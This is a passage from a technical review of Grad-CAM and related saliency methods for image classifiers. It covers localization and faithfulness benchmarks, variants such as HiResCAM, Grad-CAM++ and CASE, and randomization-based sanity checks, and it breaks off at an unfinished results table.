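Grad-CAM localized objects clearly better than the input gradient. Its lead over CAM came from CAM's modified network misclassifying more images, since each misclassification counted as a localization error. When the class was right, CAM drew slightly better boxes. CAM also had a lower localization error when the network could make five guesses per image, at 45.14% against 46.41% for Grad-CAM.

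The comparison is also less controlled than it appears in the table. The localization errors for CAM and the gradient are identical to those published earlier by Zhou and colleagues, who drew CAM's boxes at 20% of the maximum instead of 15%. Grad-CAM's error also varied with cropping, from 56.51% with ten crops of each image to 59.65% with one, a larger difference than the one between Grad-CAM and CAM.

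Localization error is also a poor measure of whether a map is class-discriminative. Replacing the derivatives with their absolute values lowered the single-crop error to 58.19%, and using guided backpropagation's rule at each ReLU lowered it to 59.14%. But Selvaraju and colleagues report that guided backpropagation's rule made the maps worse at separating classes. They point out that the test can't fully measure this, since most ImageNet photographs contain only one class.

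CAM maps can also serve as rough starting points for training a network to outline objects. Replacing them with Grad-CAM maps raised the overlap between the network's outlines and the correct ones from 44.6% to 49.6% on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of photographs. This test is better evidence for preferring Grad-CAM, though it measures how useful the maps are for another task, not how faithful they are.

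### The pointing game

The pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues devised along with c-MWP, counts a hit if the brightest point of a map falls on an object of the class being explained. It uses only classes present in the image, so a method isn't penalised for highlighting a zebra when the class is "bird" and there is no bird.

Selvaraju and colleagues therefore changed the evaluation. They computed maps for GoogLeNet's top five predicted classes on images from COCO, a dataset of photographs that usually contain several objects. If a map's maximum was below a threshold, the method rejected the class, and rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%.

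This score combines how well a method rejects absent classes with how well it locates present ones. If two of the five classes are present, a method that correctly rejects the other three scores 60% even if it points to the wrong place for both present classes. The result therefore doesn't show how much of Grad-CAM's ten-point lead came from better pointing.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested pointing alone on a captioning network. They made a map for each word that named a visible object and checked whether the map's brightest point fell on an object the word named. Over 1,000 COCO images, it did in 30.0% of cases.

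### Agreement with occlusion

To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with the effects of covering parts of the image. An occlusion map records how much the class score falls when a patch covers each location. They computed the rank correlation between the two kinds of map, which is 1 if both put the locations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The averages over 2,510 PASCAL VOC 2007 images were:

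| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than all existing methods. Their results support this for the methods they tested, but all the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.254 means one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

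Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because Grad-CAM sets all negative evidence to zero while an occlusion map still ranks those locations. Occlusion is also an imperfect standard, because its result depends on the patch size. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Even so, a correlation this low means that a Grad-CAM map can't replace covering parts of the image and measuring how the score changes.

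### Two diagnostic examples

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to help find a gender bias in a dataset. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. It did well on similar pictures but reached only 82% accuracy on a gender-balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. The researchers then counted the training pictures and confirmed the imbalance, finding that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Accuracy rose to 90% after they added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, which confirmed that the imbalance had hurt the network's performance.

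In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities for both animals fell below 10⁻¹⁶, but the Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the right animals. They present this as robustness to manipulated images. It also means that a convincing map for a class is no evidence that the network assigns that class a high probability.

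### How widely researchers use it

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, describe CAM and the methods derived from it as one of the most widely used families of visual explanation. They attribute Grad-CAM's wide use to its simplicity and the range of networks it can explain. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists similar practical advantages for tissue images, but warns that users must choose the layer carefully.

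Reviews of medical imaging from 2026 give some numbers:

- In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, 21 of 32 studies used Grad-CAM or another CAM method, while four used integrated gradients or conventional saliency maps.
- In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of 76 uses of an explanation method. Attention maps came next with nine.
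- In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 47 of 127 studies used an explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM is therefore the usual choice among medical researchers who explain their networks, but many do not explain them. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found any explanation method in only 40 of 213 studies.

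Researchers also apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers, which lack the convolutional feature maps it was designed for. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, screened about 550 papers from a few major venues and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers. Of these, 135 (77%) used the maps only as illustrations, 17 used them for quantitative analysis, and 23 built them into a larger method, where a misleading map can affect the system's output as well as the reader's impression.

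## Where Grad-CAM misleads and what its variants change

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients, and so ignores how the gradients vary across positions. Suppose a feature map has two positions, both with an activation of 2, and gradients of 1 and −1. The first position raises the score and the second lowers it. The gradients average to 0, so this feature map adds nothing to Grad-CAM's heatmap. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives 2 and −2, which shows both effects.

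With other gradients, the averaging puts highlights in the wrong place:

| Gradients | Grad-CAM | Position by position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | 2 and −2 |
| 3 and −1 | 2 and 2 | 6 and −2 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |

In the middle row, Grad-CAM highlights a position that lowered the score. In the last row, it highlights one that does not affect the score. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) demonstrates this last failure in a trained VGG-like network built so that it could not use the lower part of the image. Most CAM methods still gave positive values there.

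### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging. Their map is

H_c(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) × ∂S_c/∂Aₖ(i, j),

which is gradient times input applied to feature maps instead of pixels.

They proved that this map is exact at the last convolutional layer when a single fully connected layer turns the feature maps into scores. The score is then a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias, and the gradient for each activation is its weight. Each cell of the map therefore equals what that position adds to the score, and the cells sum to the score minus the bias. Grad-CAM replaces the weights within each feature map with their average, so its cells generally aren't contributions to the score.

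The proof distinguishes HiResCAM from Grad-CAM only for some architectures. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet use global average pooling, so averaging the gradients loses no information, and HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM. In VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, neither method has a guarantee, and HiResCAM can fail under saturation, as gradient times input does. Draelos and Carin used versions of ResNet and DenseNet without the pooling so that the methods would give different maps.

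Draelos and Carin showed 42 crowd workers unlabeled pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the ResNet version. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71% of the answers called Grad-CAM's highlight bigger and 14% called HiResCAM's bigger. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped the marked objects slightly more, at 31.8% against 29.1%. HiResCAM is exact for this network, so the maps that looked better were less accurate. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with objects should never be used to test faithfulness, since a network may rely on an object's surroundings.

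### Between the average and the full gradient

LayerCAM also works position by position, but it sets negative gradients to zero first. As Eshghi and colleagues explain, this lets it collect fine detail from earlier layers. However, LayerCAM can also give a positive score to a position that counts against the class. If two feature maps both have an activation of 2 at a position, with gradients of 1 and −3, HiResCAM scores it 2 − 6 = −4, while LayerCAM scores it 2.

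*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) treats Grad-CAM and HiResCAM as the two ends of a scale. It arranges the gradients in a table with one row per position and one column per feature map. HiResCAM uses this table unchanged, and Grad-CAM replaces each entry with its column's average. SVD-Fusion CAM applies the singular value decomposition, which spectral integrated gradients uses on images, and keeps only the k strongest patterns. Suppose two feature maps both have a gradient of 2 at the first position and 0 at the second. A single pattern (k = 1) reproduces this table exactly, while Grad-CAM changes every entry to 1.

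Their theorem concerns small changes in the activations, ΔA. The score changes by approximately the sum of each activation's change times its gradient. If another table W takes the place of G, the error in this sum is at most

‖G − W‖ × ‖ΔA‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Of all tables built from k patterns, theirs makes this limit smallest. Grad-CAM's table is a single pattern that is uniform across positions, so it can never do better than their table with k = 1.

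By the same criterion, HiResCAM is better than SVD-Fusion CAM because its error is zero. SVD-Fusion CAM discards much of the gradient, since it uses one pattern for photographs and three for brain scans. The strongest pattern holds 30% to 35% of the gradient's sum of squares, and the first five together hold 63% to 69%. The theorem is a reason to prefer SVD-Fusion CAM to Grad-CAM, but only experiments could justify preferring it to HiResCAM.

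The next table gives results for brain scans with tumours. Lift is the share of the map's total that falls inside the tumour, divided by the tumour's share of the image, so a uniform map scores 1. Pointing is how often the brightest point lies in the tumour. Deletion and insertion track the network's confidence as the highest-ranked pixels are removed or restored. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for insertion.

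| Method | Lift | Pointing | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.9% | 0.465 | 0.823 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.76 | 23.6% | 0.515 | 0.766 |
| LayerCAM | 1.67 | 30.7% | 0.492 | 0.806 |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 25.4% | 0.442 | 0.840 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 2.19 | 25.8% | 0.453 | 0.845 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 2.31 | 43.3% | 0.510 | 0.847 |

SVD-Fusion CAM is the best at finding tumours, but it does not clearly improve on HiResCAM in deletion and insertion tests. On photographs, HiResCAM scored best on both.

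LayerCAM's good pointing score is less impressive than it looks. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues gave the final classifying layer random weights, LayerCAM's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the originals, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for HiResCAM. The likely cause is that LayerCAM discards negative gradients, as guided backpropagation does. (They tested LayerCAM on the deepest layer, although its purpose is to use earlier ones.)

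### Several objects of the same class

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018) starts from a different consequence of averaging, which is that smaller parts or instances of an object can appear fainter. For example, an image might contain three instances, each activating a different feature map. Each map has 80 positions, with 15 active in the first, 4 in the second and 2 in the third. Both the activation and the gradient are 1 at active positions and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest instance appears 7.5 times fainter than the largest.

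Grad-CAM++ replaces the average by a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ αₖ(i, j) × ReLU(∂Y/∂Aₖ(i, j)).

Here Y is exp(S_c). Setting each α to 1 divided by the number of active positions would give all three maps in the example a weight of 1. For real networks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive a general formula, which simplifies to

αₖ(i, j) = 1 / (2 + gₖ(i, j) × Σₐᵦ Aₖ(a, b)),

where gₖ(i, j) is the gradient of the score S_c at that position and the sum runs over the whole feature map.

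The Grad-CAM++ paper tested the method by multiplying each photograph by its map and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. On ImageNet, confidence fell by an average of 36.8% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% with Grad-CAM. Thirteen people also chose the map that best described the object. Grad-CAM++ received 44% of the votes and Grad-CAM 22%, with the rest undecided. Both tests favour larger highlights. A map that lets more of the photograph through tends to preserve more confidence, whether or not the network needed the extra area.

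Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found errors in the derivation of Grad-CAM++. The derivation has far more unknowns than equations, and it treats the α values as constants although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare the second error to solving αx = x² for α by differentiating both sides with α fixed, which gives α = 2x instead of α = x.

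The formula also has little effect in practice. Across 10,000 photographs, Lerma and Lucas found that α was usually close to 1/2, because the second term in the denominator was small compared with 2. In one typical image, most values of that term lay between −0.2 and 0.15. If the gradients in the example above are 0.01 instead of 1, the term is 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02 for the three maps. The largest instance then gets about 7 times the weight of the smallest, which is hardly better than the 7.5 times it gets with Grad-CAM. Occasionally the denominator came close to zero, and α reached values as extreme as −1.4 million.

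Lerma and Lucas therefore compared Grad-CAM++ with a version of Grad-CAM that simply averages the positive gradients. They again multiplied each photograph by its map and measured the network's confidence in the correct class. Confidence was 1.24 to 1.27 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM, depending on whether the maps explained scores or probabilities. With the simple version, it was 1.16 to 1.25 times as high as with Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM++ beat the simple version by only 1% to 6%. Most of the gain thus comes from dropping negative gradients. Some software already drops them under the name Grad-CAM, so two people who report using Grad-CAM may have used different methods.

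The gain also depends on the measure. In the photographs that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used, Grad-CAM++ overlapped the marked objects better than Grad-CAM did (42.8% against 37.8%). But its deletion and insertion scores, which measure faithfulness to the model, were worse on both the photographs and brain scans. None of these comparisons reports results separately for images with several instances of the same class, the case that motivated Grad-CAM++.

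The original problem has simpler solutions. In networks with global average pooling, the gradient is the same at active and inactive positions, so a small instance loses no weight. In other networks, HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position, which gives every active position in the example a value of 1.

### What a coarse grid cannot show

A 7 by 7 map of a 224 by 224 photograph has one value for each block of 32 by 32 pixels. If a bird's eye and beak lie in the same block, the map can't show which one mattered, even when enlarged.

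Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues express the limit as the number of grid cells a target covers, which is the target's share of the image times the number of cells in the grid. An object that fills 2% of a photograph covers about one cell of a 7 by 7 grid and four cells of a 14 by 14 grid. After enlargement, a map's brightest point lies at the centre of a cell, so the map can miss a smaller target that lies between centres, however good the weights are.

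Pituitary tumours filled 1.4% of the brain scans on average, which is about 0.9 of a cell in the last layer's 8 by 8 grid. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of these scans, about as often as a random point would. HiResCAM's brightest point did so in 5.7%. SVD-Fusion CAM reached 7.3% using one layer, and 27.7% after adding a map from an earlier layer with a 30 by 30 grid.

They recommend adding a finer layer when the target covers fewer than about four cells. Their geometric argument for four is loose, since any square target one cell wide contains a cell centre, but their measurements on photographs support the rule. The finer layer began to reduce both the map's concentration on the object and its overlap with the object once the object covered between 3.3 and 4.5 cells.

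Grad-CAM can still miss a tumour that covers enough grid cells. Two other kinds of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, covered 2.5 and 3.0 cells, yet Grad-CAM pointed to gliomas in 9.4% of scans and meningiomas in 46.9%. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise gliomas partly by swelling outside the marked outline, in which case even a faithful map would miss the tumour.

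A sharper map is not necessarily more faithful. In the table for brain scans, the finer layer improved the pointing score from 25.8% to 43.3% but worsened the deletion score from 0.453 to 0.510. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute the worse deletion score to the test itself, because removing scattered pixels damages an image less than removing a solid patch. They may be right, but the main evidence for the finer map is then its pointing score, which measures agreement with a doctor's outline rather than faithfulness to the model. HiResCAM's guarantee also no longer holds in earlier layers, because more nonlinear layers lie between the map and the score. Eshghi and colleagues warn that higher resolution can amplify noise.

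Even a cell's position is only an approximate guide to which pixels influenced it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls the step from a cell to the pixels beneath it "a huge leap of trust", though a reasonable one because convolutions preserve local information. Successive filters and pooling steps make the region that can influence a cell much larger than the block of pixels to which the heatmap assigns its value. In VGG-16, the region is 196 pixels wide at the last convolutional layer, while the block is 16 pixels wide. A highlight on a boat could therefore come from the water around it.

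### Similar maps for different classes

Grad-CAM can separate a cat from a dog in the same photograph. *CASE* (Williamson, Dwyer and Ji, 2025) uses a harder test, which compares the maps for the network's first and second choices of class for the same image. It takes the top 5% of pixels in each map and calculates what share the two sets have in common. Two random sets would share 5%.

For each network, they sampled 1,000 validation images and kept those that it classified correctly. A method passes if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test shows that the median overlap is below 50%, which is a lenient threshold. The table gives the p-values on ImageNet, where a value below 0.05 is a pass:

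| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passes only on DenseNet. Because the test is one-sided, a p-value of 1 means that the overlap was mostly above 50%, not just that evidence was lacking.

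On CIFAR-100, Williamson and colleagues report results only for DenseNet. They trained it with five random seeds, and every method passed each time. They take this as a sign that DenseNet's features are unusually specific to each class, but their follow-up suggests the choice of layer explains the result. They had used the last convolution, which in DenseNet-201 produces only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that reach the classifier. When they switched to the layer that contains all 1,920, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed on ImageNet.

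The failures don't prove that the maps are wrong, because the top two classes are often similar, such as two kinds of lizard, and the same animal may be evidence for both. The grid adds to the overlap, since 5% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image covers only about two and a half cells in a 7 by 7 map. In ResNet, Grad-CAM fails even though its cell values before the ReLU are exact contributions to the class score. The test does show that a user can't learn from such a map why the network chose one lizard over the other.

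### Explaining a difference between scores

Answering that question requires a different target: the difference between the two species' scores. Suppose the lizard's body adds 5 to both scores, while its throat adds 2 to the first species' score and nothing to the second's. Separate maps for the two species are both brightest on the body. A map of the difference gives 0 for the body and 2 for the throat.

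Finer-CAM explains why a class scores higher than a similar reference class. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) justify comparing scores in this way by noting that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. They subtract the mean of the other classes' scores, their maximum, or a smooth compromise between the two from the score of the class being explained.

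Subtracting the mean of the other 999 class scores gives very different maps from subtracting their maximum. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, subtracting the mean gave almost the same maps as Grad-CAM, with a mean squared difference below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is probably because features that raise some of the other scores lower others, so their mean hardly changes. Subtracting the maximum, which contrasts the class with its highest-scoring alternative, changed the maps much more (0.03 to 0.09).

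Piland and colleagues regard the mean version's closeness to Grad-CAM as an advantage, because they want protection against manipulation. They retrained each network for one pass through the data so that Grad-CAM would highlight the edges of the picture. For ResNet, Grad-CAM's maps changed by 0.232 on average, and those from the mean version by only 0.057. One would expect this if the retraining worked largely by adding the same function to every score. The mean version gave no protection for ConvNeXt, and an attacker who knew about it could train against it directly. Subtracting the mean is also of little use for comparing two lizards, since the resulting map is nearly the same as Grad-CAM's.

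CASE removes shared evidence more aggressively. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients to get ḡ, and removes the part of the target's gradient g that points in the same direction:

g⊥ = g − (g·ḡ / ‖ḡ‖²) × ḡ.

CASE then multiplies g⊥, the part of the target's gradient perpendicular to its rivals' gradient, by the activations. Suppose the gradients for two feature maps are (3, 1) for the target and (2, 0) for its rivals. Subtracting the rivals' gradient from the target's gives (1, 1), which shows that both feature maps favour the target. But g⊥ is (0, 1), because CASE discards everything along the direction of the rivals' gradient, including the target's lead on the first map. CASE can therefore hide real evidence for choosing the target.

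CASE's perfect record in the overlap test also follows partly from its design. When the network often confuses the top two classes, each class's map leaves out what it shares with the other. Williamson and colleagues therefore also removed the top pixels and measured the fall in confidence. CASE did about as well as Grad-CAM on all four networks. On VGG, its average fall of 0.132 was smaller than LayerCAM's 0.154 and Score-CAM's 0.147. (Williamson and colleagues write that Grad-CAM++ beat it there too, but they report a fall of only 0.102 for Grad-CAM++.) A contrastive map should find the pixels whose removal narrows the gap between the two classes, so a fall in confidence isn't quite the right test for it.

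### What the gradient adds

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM need no gradients. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map, masks the image with it and uses the resulting class score to set the map's weight. Ablation-CAM removes each feature map in turn and measures how far the score falls. Both methods measure the effect of a large change, so they can detect a feature whose gradient has vanished because of saturation.

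Methods such as Score-CAM need a forward pass for every feature map. Piland and colleagues measured 1,160 milliseconds per image for Score-CAM and 52 for Grad-CAM, while Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found an eightfold difference on their system. These methods still give each feature map only one weight, so they lose location information just as Grad-CAM does. HiResCAM uses a separate derivative for each activation, and one backward pass gives all of them. In a layer with 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, removing the activations one at a time would instead take 100,352 forward passes.

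## Tests that randomize the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and checking whether the map changes. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that stays the same can't explain what the network learned. An advantage of this test is that it doesn't require knowing what the correct map looks like. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used it on LayerCAM, the maps hardly changed after they randomized the network's final layer.

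### The two tests

The weight test works as follows.

1. Compute the map for an image and a class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the scores, with small random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained layer is left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A variant randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, which shows which layers the map depends on.

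The label test checks whether a map depends on the relationship between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them right. The network could only do this by memorizing, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network for the same test images.

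"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier randomized in 17 blocks, and on small convolutional and fully connected networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The label test used only the small networks.

They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations of the pixels, one keeping the signs of the attributions and one using their absolute values. For ImageNet they added SSIM (structural similarity), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a correlation of HOGs (histograms of oriented gradients), which compares the directions of edges. Unrelated random maps scored close to zero on all four.

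### Results by method

The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. SmoothGrad's maps also changed substantially when the labels were random.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test because their maps showed no change on any network or dataset, however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues tested one network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, and its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a completely random network. This fits the proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation roughly redraws the image when the weights are random. The maps did change in the label test, but they still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them as explanations.

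In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception were given random weights. The rank correlation with the original maps also stayed high when absolute values were compared. When the signs were kept, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights.

Grad-CAM's pass was not unanimous either. On SSIM it sat with guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the methods whose maps changed least.

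### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks where an image's brightness changes sharply. It uses no network or training data, so it is bound to fail both tests. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some attribution maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. They warn of confirmation bias, since someone who sees the outline of a bird can easily assume it is why the network answered "bird".

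Even the plain gradient can act as an edge detector in a simple network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that applies one small filter at every position in the image, passes the results through a ReLU and sums them. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on.

For example, suppose a long row of pixels drops in brightness from 4 to 1, and the unit at each pixel computes 3 times the pixel on its right minus 2 times the pixel on its left. Far from the drop, every unit is on and every pixel has a gradient of 3 − 2 = 1. The two units at the drop compute 3 × 1 − 2 × 4 = −5 and switch off. The four pixels around the drop then have gradients of 3, 3, −2 and −2, so the map shows an edge.

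### Signs and black pixels

An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo's group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that integrated gradients maps for handwritten digits barely changed when the weights were random. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly, who helped develop integrated gradients, traced this result to two choices in the analysis.

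One was taking absolute values, which hides the fact that randomizing the weights flips the signs of many attributions. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

The other choice was to include black pixels, whose attributions are always zero with a black baseline. They make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image, and shared zeros are enough to produce a high rank correlation. If a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining values are positive and unrelated, the correlation is about

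3p / (3p + (1 − p)²),

which is 0.86 for p = 0.5 and 0.98 for p = 0.8. A correlation near 1 therefore says almost nothing about the network.

When computed over only the non-black pixels, the correlation of absolute values dropped sharply once the output layer was randomized, then levelled off at about 0.4. It can't go much lower, because both networks' attributions are multiplied by the same pixel brightnesses. Two random vectors multiplied by the same digit had an average correlation of 0.42.

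The reply is right about the numbers, and the 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports correlations both with and without signs. But the reply doesn't solve the problem for maps of absolute values, which many people look at and which still show the outline after the model is randomized. Sundararajan and Taly agree that the display needs more work, and they don't argue that their result makes integrated gradients trustworthy.

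Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, confirmed the role of the input multiplication by leaving it out. Without it, the maps for a photograph looked random from the third randomized layer on, and the SSIM was about half as high as with it. For a language model that classifies the sentiment of a sentence, the similarity fell to about zero with or without the multiplication. They suggest this happens because a word's attribution is a sum over the many numbers that represent the word, and positive and negative values cancel. The experiments were small, with at most ten images and ten sentences, but the paper's advice to compare maps with and without the multiplication is easy to follow.

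### Images that contain only one object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in these tests. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may also respond mostly to it. The two maps can then look alike even if the attribution method is sound. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object, may cause the same problem.

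They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to something different from a random one:

- One network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- Two networks saw digits with an added rectangle, an added circle or nothing added. One had to name the shape and the other the digit.
- One network saw two photographs in a single image, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only objects from the first of two groups counted, so the correct answer was "espresso".

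Guided backpropagation passed in all three tasks. In the last one, its map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its map for a random network highlighted both photographs. The plain gradient did the same in the tasks with two objects.

Yona and Greenfeld show example maps but report no similarity scores. The examples are still enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They don't show that the method is safe for an ordinary photograph classifier, where the 2018 failure still applies. They also don't address the evidence that the method barely responds to the choice of class, because they compare different networks rather than different classes in one network.

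Their objection applies at least as strongly to the label test, which they did not examine. A network that memorizes digits with shuffled labels can only use the strokes, so even a perfect map would show the digit.

### Noise, and what top-down randomization leaves intact

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from two tests that gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient methods when they randomized the network, but better when they blurred the highest-ranked parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction. The same was true of several variants of LRP, which some of the researchers had helped to invent.

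Part of their explanation is that the test rewards noise. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of maps A and B within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For two unrelated noisy maps, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor, which is the best possible result. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise every time would pass with top marks. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so their good scores may partly reflect this.

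The formula may also explain Grad-CAM's odd result. Where both maps are blank, the covariance and variances are zero and the factor is C/C = 1. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so two of its maps can share large blank areas even when their highlights differ.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely if the lower layers keep their trained weights. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, whether their weights are trained or random, so the lake should get a low attribution in both cases. In residual networks, skip connections also carry much of the signal past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the network's class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

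Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one activation is ten times as large as another and both get random weights. When the larger one contributes positively, the smaller one contributes more only about 3% of the time.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how quickly their maps change. They are a weaker defense of a map that stays the same when every layer is random, because no trained layer is left to preserve anything. Guided backpropagation's maps did not change even then. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization affects a map at all.

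### Repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One of these, the smooth version, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomizes the model from the bottom layer up. As Binder and colleagues would predict, the gradient and SmoothGrad did worse once the averaging had removed noise, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the difference.

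Their efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It measures how much more disordered the map becomes when the whole network is random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before.

The entropy comes from a histogram of the attribution values. If three quarters of the values fall in one bin and a quarter in another, the entropy is 0.56. If randomizing the network makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the score is 0.23.

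Under the efficient version of the test, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. This ranking should be given little weight, because the score is computed from a histogram, which ignores where the values are in the map. If randomizing the network moved every highlight to the other side of the image, the score would be 0, the same as for a map that hadn't changed.

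Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests themselves, checking whether their scores stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. One of the repaired versions did best in all 16 settings, but no version scored above 0.74, where 1 is perfect. They conclude that all the attribution methods they tried pass the yes-or-no check, since every map changed to some degree. Adebayo and colleagues had reported no change for guided backpropagation, so whether a method passes depends partly on how much change one requires.

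### How researchers use the test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now routinely run the test when they propose or compare methods. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) runs it from the top down, from the bottom up and one layer at a time, and treats low correlations as confirmation that a new method depends on the model. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses the efficient version for remote-sensing images.

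*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how the similarity measure can decide the outcome. After complete randomization, the maps that its network produces as part of its own prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which looks like a clear failure, but the patches' rank correlation was negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped about as much as chance would predict. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (5, 6) and (6, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though they rank their two patches in opposite orders.

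*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the weight test with 565 ImageNet photographs. Each cell below gives the rank correlation of absolute values, then the HOG correlation, between the maps of the trained and randomized networks. Values near zero mean the map changed.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a transformer) |
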